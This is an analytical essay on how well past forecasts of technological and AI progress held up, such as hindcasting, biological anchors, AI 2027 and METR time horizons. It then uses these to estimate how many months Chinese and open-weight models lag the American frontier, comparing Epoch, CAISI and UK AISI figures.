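In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued because companies kept hiring more researchers, not because each one became better at improving chips. The research effort needed to keep the same pace doubled about every ten years.

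The rise in research effort fits the part of Kurzweil's law in which growing resources push technology forward. But each researcher contributed less to progress even with far better computers, which contradicts his constant a. The effort needed would rise by only 3.5 percent in six months, so the effect over a short lead is small. It matters a great deal over a decade, and a trend that depends on rising effort will slow when the money or the people run out. Whether AI systems can make up for a shortage of researchers depends on how much they speed up AI research.

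In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data. In his model, growth can explode if computing easily replaces other inputs such as labour. If an explosion were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital owners should be receiving a rising share of income. He found no speedup in productivity growth, and capital's share had risen too slowly to suggest that an explosion was near. His data predate today's AI systems, and the early part of a hyperbola looks almost flat, so these tests could miss an acceleration until it was well under way.

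Nordhaus's question about replacing other inputs also affects how much a lead is worth today. Suppose output is proportional to AI capability raised to the power 0.1, with everything else fixed. A leader whose AI is 2.8 times as productive as the follower's would then produce only 11 percent more. The lead would be worth much more if AI could also replace the inputs that limit output.

### Leads on a series of S-curves

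Kurzweil and Modis agree that each technology levels off. An S-curve rises fastest in the middle, so a lead measured in points is largest there, even though the ratio between leader and follower falls throughout. If the ceiling is 100 points, the early doubling time is four months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is one point ahead two years before it reaches the midpoint. The gap peaks at 25 points three months after the leader passes the midpoint and is less than 3 points two years after.

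A leader can use this only if it knows where it is on the curve. Modis proposes estimating that from how often new products replace old ones. In his model, the small S-curves within a large one last longest around the middle and get shorter towards the end. If new products appear three times as often as they used to, he would estimate that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil treats shorter intervals as a sign of acceleration, so the same run of frequent AI releases could support either man's view. Modis's table also gives equally short product lives at 13 percent of the ceiling, so his rule works only if one knows that product lives were getting longer before they got shorter.

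A new technology can also put the follower ahead. Suppose both developers are two years past the midpoint, with the leader less than 3 points ahead. The follower then starts using a new method that can add another 100 points at the same speed, and the old leader starts three months later. When the new curve reaches its midpoint, the former follower is 13 points ahead, and the old lead has almost disappeared. In Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress, reasoning was a second curve of this kind. A developer six months ahead with today's methods may therefore have no lead on the next curve.

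## How earlier trend forecasts turned out

The same events can support either Kurzweil or Modis. Forecasts people made before knowing the outcome are a harder test. The record for AI is short, but researchers have tested simple trend forecasts on dozens of other technologies.

### Hindcasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for products as different as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They picked a date in the past, forecast later costs from the data up to that date, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This method is called **hindcasting**. Their model is a **random walk with drift**:

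y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock. A forecaster using an ordinary trend line expects costs to return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks accumulate.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then proportional to

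τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The two are equal when τ = m, so trend error contributes more than shocks when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead.

In more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts. They were larger than the simplest version implies, because a good or bad year tended to affect the next one. Allowing for this roughly doubled the expected squared error. Some evidence suggested that progress was slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, but few of the technologies have records that long.

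The test is somewhat biased in favor of trend forecasts because it excludes technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

The model also gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. To find it, one divides the expected difference between their log costs after τ years by the standard deviation of that difference, then looks up the result in a normal distribution. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar panels get about 10 percent cheaper each year, while an imaginary rival starts at a third of their price and stays there. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years (ln(3)/0.10). More random variation in either price doesn't change that date, but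 it makes a much earlier or later crossing more likely.

Farmer and Lafond assumed that costs fall exponentially with time, a generalised form of Moore's law. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy and colleagues compared several laws in 2013 on nearly the same data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, according to their summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

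Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt) and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. For the same reason, AI forecasts based on time and those based on compute will agree as long as compute grows steadily. They will diverge if compute growth slows, and past data give little basis for choosing between them.

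### Hardware, brains and biological anchors

Early forecasts of AI often compared computers with the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2001 essay put the figure at 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023.

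Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second. Moravec's forecast therefore held up well, but Kurzweil's was about seven years too early, since his formula gives the card's performance per $1,000 for late 2015. Counting faster, less precise arithmetic narrows that gap but doesn't close it. The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by a factor of 200, so even a perfect hardware forecast would have left the date of "brain-level" computing uncertain by many years.

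In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked how much computing it would take to train a brain-like system. Her report on "biological anchors" tried to date transformative AI, which she defined as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25 (AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021)). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out her method:

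1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network of that size would need today.
3. Reduce this requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate when someone could afford what remains, given cheaper chips, a growing economy and a growing share of it spent on AI.

Cotra used several anchors for the amount of computation, up to all the brain activity in the history of evolution, and averaged the results. Her central date was around 2050, but two years later she moved it to about 2040.

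Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks Ajeya Cotra's inputs against later data. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much. But she assumed algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30 percent a year, and the later estimate is 200 percent. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain.

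Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She used a lower rate because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress on the benchmark was slower, because the image task was already easy and left less room for improvement than frontier AI does. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others.

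Together with smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x that Cotra's model and a later revision had assumed. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years at the faster rate, compared with about 22 at the slower one. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a larger difference for the revised model, about 12x a year against 2.5x. With the newer figures, that model predicts that AI will be able to automate the whole economy by around 2030.

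Critics had seen part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. Cotra herself gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

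Correcting that one input would have brought the model's date close to current forecasts, but this shows only that the corrected model matches other forecasts. Nobody can check its date until transformative AI arrives or clearly fails to. A forecaster who had estimated faster algorithmic progress might also have changed other uncertain inputs, because a date of 2030 would have seemed absurd in 2020.

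### Test scores and the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned professional forecasts for four benchmarks. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of resistance to manipulated images.

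In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and reports results from a separate survey of forecasters. The table combines some of these results with Steinhardt's MATH result.

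| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
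| Rivals' distance behind the leading company, late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The project found that progress on measurable quantities, averaged across categories, had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of the fifteen concern compute, which the authors consider less informative. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would push the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

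One of the scores depends on which version of the forecast is used. Programming time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. The scenario was never their joint best guess. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

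Larger groups have had mixed results too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly close, although those for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, were 20 points too low. Forecasts were worse for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, later asked its panel about these problems, and the median expert predicted a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from results since the survey, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that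 the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores isn't enough to predict when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But someone who thinks benchmarks leave out much of what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and human-level AI to arrive late.

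### A one-year test of METR's trend

METR's time horizons allow a simple test. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled every 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, by which time the trend predicted

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes,

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The result was almost four times the forecast, and progress over the year matched a doubling time of about 97 days.

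Part of the difference could come from changes in measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the larger set of tasks, which increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. With the new tasks' long-run doubling time of 196 days, the forecast rises only to 3.4 hours.

The March 2026 correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, doesn't explain the difference either. Opus 4.6's first published figure was 14.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, so the 12-hour figure probably includes the correction. Even if it were cut by another 20 percent, it would still be three times the forecast.

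The wide interval around Opus 4.6's result, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is a bigger problem. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast, so the old trend was very probably too slow, but the range is too wide to show by how much. From a starting point of exactly one hour, it allows doubling times from about 57 to 144 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide to reveal trends over short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

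METR's estimates for recent periods would have done better. A doubling time of 131 days gives 6.2 hours, and one of 89 days gives 14.8 hours. METR made both estimates in January 2026 using models from the year in question, so neither is a forecast of that year.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Opus 4.6 reached about half that median within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reports that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, four of them reliably. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR may be unable to check this new guess, because its results for GPT-5.6 Sol already varied widely.

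Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a team can divide a project that would take one person months. If AI systems can divide such projects too, a model that handles two-week tasks might make progress on much larger ones. The time one person needs would then rise far faster than the difficulty of the work.

### Which way the errors run

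Forecasters seem to predict inputs best. Moravec's hardware forecast and Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices all came close. Chips and data centres take years to plan and build, so forecasters have much of the information in advance. Algorithmic efficiency is the exception. Researchers have to infer it from results and still disagree widely about how fast it is improving, so the 200 percent estimate against which Cotra's forecast did so badly is uncertain too.

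Test scores have more often risen faster than forecast, but whether forecasts turn out too low or too high depends partly on the test. When the best score is near zero, as on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, a forecaster can be badly wrong only by guessing too low or by expecting a breakthrough that doesn't come. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was already 72 percent, so there was little room for scores to beat the forecast. A forecaster who predicts ability equally well in both cases will therefore tend to look too cautious on new tests and too bold on old ones.

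Forecasts of when broad milestones will arrive are the weakest of the three. Forecasters keep revising the dates, both earlier and later, and each revision is a change of opinion that may also be wrong. Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

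The forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress are also less independent than they seem. Steinhardt's forecasters, Cotra and the people who extended METR's older trend were all surprised by the same few years of rapid progress, so it would be a mistake to add a separate correction for each forecast.

Famous forecasts are also a poor sample. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo partly because he had written an unusually accurate forecast in 2021. Even that forecast expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024, though they came in late 2022, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Many people published forecasts in 2021, and hardly anyone goes back to the ones that were obscure and wrong. Surveys with a fixed list of questions avoid some of this problem because the organisers have to score the dull results as well as the striking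 ones.

### What a wrong rate does to an estimated lead

An error in the rate of progress affects an estimate of today's lead less than a forecast of a distant date, because for a lead the error compounds over only a few months. Correcting the annual growth in effective compute from 3.6x to 10.7x raises the value of a six-month lead from 1.9x to 3.3x, but it moved the projected date of transformative AI by more than a decade. For time horizons, replacing a doubling time of 207 days with one of 97 days raises the value of a six-month lead from 1.8x to 3.7x.

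An error in the length of the lead can matter more than an error in the pace of progress. Suppose an analyst in April 2025 expected the leading company to be six months ahead, the middle of the *AI 2027* range, and capability to double every four months. That implies a 2.8x gap in capability. If progress ran at 65 percent of that pace, the gap would be 2.0x. If the pace held but the lead was one month, the middle of the range AI Futures Project later reported, the gap would be 1.2x. One reader of the group's review doubted that any company had an overall lead, since each was ahead in different areas. If so, forecasters should not have expressed the lead as a single number of months.

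Random variation can also reverse a lead even when the forecast rate is exactly right. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose two developers improve at that average rate, with independent shocks of that size, and one starts six months ahead, a gap of 0.25 in log cost. After a year, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.24 × √2, or 0.34, so the follower has a 23 percent chance of being ahead. If shocks carry over from year to year, the chance after two years is about 33 percent.

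AI developers buy similar chips and read the same papers, so their shocks are not independent, and the follower's true chance of overtaking may be lower. Faster progress wouldn't necessarily make the lead safer, because among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more, roughly in proportion. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month lead would be twice as large a gap, but the typical shock would also double, so the follower's chance of overtaking would stay about the same.

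## How far behind the followers are

To project what a lead is worth, we need to know how long it is as well as how fast AI is progressing, and published estimates of its length disagree even for a single model. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead in advanced AI gone. Until then, policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. One analyst applied several methods to Kimi K3 and got lags ranging from about six weeks to eleven months.

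### Looking back and looking forward

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The backward-looking measure, the calendar lag, is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking measure is how long after the leader reached today's frontier the follower will reach it, which requires a forecast.

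Both questions are hard to answer because developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps and there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the follower's score. An analyst can count from the model just below that score, which overstates the lag, or from the model just above it, which understates the lag. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the lines are. Trend lines smooth out the luck of individual releases, but they depend on the choice of curve and would hide a real, sudden catch-up.

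On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of economically useful tasks, Kimi K3 scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. These had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, respectively, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. The lag estimated from trend lines was 2.9 months.

Kimi K3 had a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months, while comparing trend lines gave an estimate of 6.1 months.

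To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April. The model had no official ECI score, so he converted its score on Anthropic's version of the index and got about 161. Moonshot's trend reaches that level on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch. The trend for all leading Chinese models reaches it in March 2027, after 11 months, with a 90 percent range of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

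| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 months |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, trend for all Chinese models | 11 months |

When Kimi K3 came out, 3.3 of the 8.6 months in the forward figure had already passed, so Moonshot's trend had only 5.3 months to go. The 8.6 months is also not the catch-up time in Gan's sense, because the Chinese trend is based on a period when American developers kept releasing models that others could learn from.

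Mythos Preview was also unusually strong for its date. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, scored 158.2 on the ECI, 2.8 points lower. That gap equals 2.4 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Part of the difference between the backward and forward lags therefore comes from using Mythos Preview as the reference point.

Kimi K3's score is also uncertain. Its 90 percent interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, roughly from the level of GPT-5.2 to that of GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 could therefore have been about three to seven months behind, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of index.

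### Lags in different abilities

The two indices disagree mainly because they test different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and unlike the ECI, it doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. Before Epoch's first results arrived, scaling01 used Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3, which was almost three points too high. The error is within the prediction's stated range, but its direction is what we would expect if Kimi K3 were especially good at the kinds of task in the Artificial Analysis index.

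Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or very long documents. Kimi K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips and ranked first for designing web pages, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. How far behind Kimi K3 was therefore depends on the task.

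The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not convert these results into months. For a defender, the difference between 0 and 20 is probably more useful to know than a lag in months.

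### The main estimates

Epoch AI has the longest record of China's lag. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

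A follower's lag averaged over all days is longer than its typical lag on release day. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches the frontier of four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day and grows steadily to ten months just before the next release, so the average is seven. Comparing Kimi K3's lag of about five months at release with Epoch's average of seven months would therefore suggest that followers have narrowed the gap when they may not have.

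This pattern may also help explain why, as Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, commentators keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. New models make headlines when they come out, which is when the lag is shortest.

The US government's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a slightly longer lag than Epoch does. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI's method resembles the ECI's but scores models on individual questions and gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included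 some that are not public.

CAISI's scale also shows how much an eight-month lag can matter on a single task. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. METR's formula would give 69 percent for an eight-month lead with a four-month doubling time. The two sets of tasks differ, and METR's formula also groups tasks by length. Each group mixes easy and hard tasks, which blurs the difference between two models on any one task.

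By July, CAISI had measured a shorter lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on its own cyber tasks. The model matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. The institute considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. The longer attacks also require a model to sustain a plan, so it may get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill.

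UK AISI had earlier measured lags in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the time of GLM-5.2. But the models GLM-5.2 caught up with came before two large jumps at the frontier, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match those two. For general abilities, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

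| Tester | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, daily since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short cyber tasks, almost 7 on long ones |

Some well-known figures measure differences in score rather than lags in time. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and called it "effectively closed", but a gap of that size can still correspond to a lag of several months. Kimi K3's preliminary score on the ECI was 2.8 percent below Claude Fable 5's score at the time, 160, yet the frontier had passed Kimi K3's level more than four months earlier. The ECI's zero point is also arbitrary, and moving it would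 change the percentage without changing the lag.

### Why four months can equal eight points

Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models, shown in the table, is hard to reconcile with its finding that these models were eight ECI points behind on average. At 14 points a year, eight points should take almost seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

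Epoch's test for whether a follower has caught up explains most of this. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the model outscores that leader in at least 5 percent of these samples. A model that is probably but not clearly worse therefore counts as having caught up. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months.

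The two-month difference is about the expected size. If the error in the difference between two scores is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the 5 percent rule allows a shortfall of up to 1.645 × s points. Two months of frontier progress is about 2.3 points, which corresponds to an s of 1.4. That is plausible even though a single model's 90 percent interval often spans about ten points, because the two models share part of that error.

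Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the frontier advances in steps. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the frontier hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. A follower that matched GPT-5 on 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 came out, would have been eight points behind the frontier. Its lag would have been 8.5 months counting from GPT-5's release, or 5.1 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, when the frontier moved past GPT-5's level. Epoch uses the later date.

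Under the strict rule, a tiny difference in scores can add months to the lag. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, while GPT-5 scored 150.00. GLM-5.1 therefore had not caught up with GPT-5 under this rule, which put it eight months behind. One more point would have cut the lag to less than five months. Some tolerance is sensible, but the 5 percent rule has the odd effect of producing shorter lags when tests are noisier, because noise makes it harder to show that the follower is worse.

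The eight-point gap Epoch measured is a better estimate of what the lead is worth than four months multiplied by 14 points a year, which gives only 4.7 points, a little over half that gap. For an analyst who needs a figure in months to combine with a growth rate, six or seven would be better than four.

The same issue affects comparisons between Epoch's own figures. Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series explain part of the difference. The stricter test for China, which allows a gap of only one point, probably explains much of the rest.

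### Did the gap widen in autumn 2026?

Reports from autumn 2026 disagree on whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead on the LiveBench benchmark at a record low of 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. In late November, Tom's Hardware warned of a gap of up to nine months in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

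The nine-month figure is a projection by Tom's Hardware. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and says the gap would grow to about nine months if new barriers to distillation slowed Chinese developers further. The outlet's September article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarised Mozilla's finding as four months.

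The article cites a measurement by Epoch AI, which put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is well above the three or four months Epoch reported earlier for open-weight models, but about the same as its seven-month average for China. We can't treat the higher figure as evidence that the gap is widening without knowing which rule Epoch used to decide that two models were level.

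There is better evidence that the lag could grow. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Each month of delay adds a month to the measured lag, even if the company's research hasn't slowed. If the chip shortage has also slowed the research, the next model will be less capable than it would have been, and the lag will grow by more than the delay.

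The gap between American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index depends partly on which tests the index includes. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on an earlier version of the index. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower score doesn't show that it is worse than the older Kimi K3.

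The reports are therefore compatible with a lag of about six months that has changed little. I think the evidence is probably too weak to claim a somewhat longer lag by the end of 2026, since only the delayed releases clearly support it.

### What the figures leave out

**Unreleased models.** Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading American developers don't always release their best ones. A backward-looking lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, so an unreleased model lengthens the lag only if it passed that level before any public model did. Mythos Preview didn't change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because public models had already passed K3's level of 155.5.

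However, a hidden model can widen the capability gap immediately. On 7 April 2026, GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best model in Epoch's data. It was 11 points behind Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161, making the gap about 40 percent larger.

Developers also have their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, though perhaps not to the same version. If American companies always used models for six weeks before releasing them and Chinese companies released theirs at once, every lag would be 1.4 months too short. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could account for about a month. The correction should be smaller than the full American delay, because Chinese developers sometimes wait too. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters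 because of the model's hacking ability.

**Tuning for public benchmarks** can distort a measured lag far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the public SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79 for Opus 4.6. On a private programming test written by CAISI, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6.

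GLM-5.2 showed a similar difference. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private test the model scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Tuning may not be the only reason, since a developer can also choose to publish just the favorable results.

American companies also tune for benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai probably cares slightly more than OpenAI or Anthropic, because its share price responds to its rankings. Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, which suggests lags based on public benchmarks are usually too short.

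Epoch recalculates ECI scores as new results arrive. Between two editions of its data, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5, so the gap between them hardly changed. Comparing one model's old score with the other's new score would make the gap almost two points too large or too small, an error of about a month and a half.

Most estimates of the lag don't account for what each model costs to run. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens in its simulated attacks, but a full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

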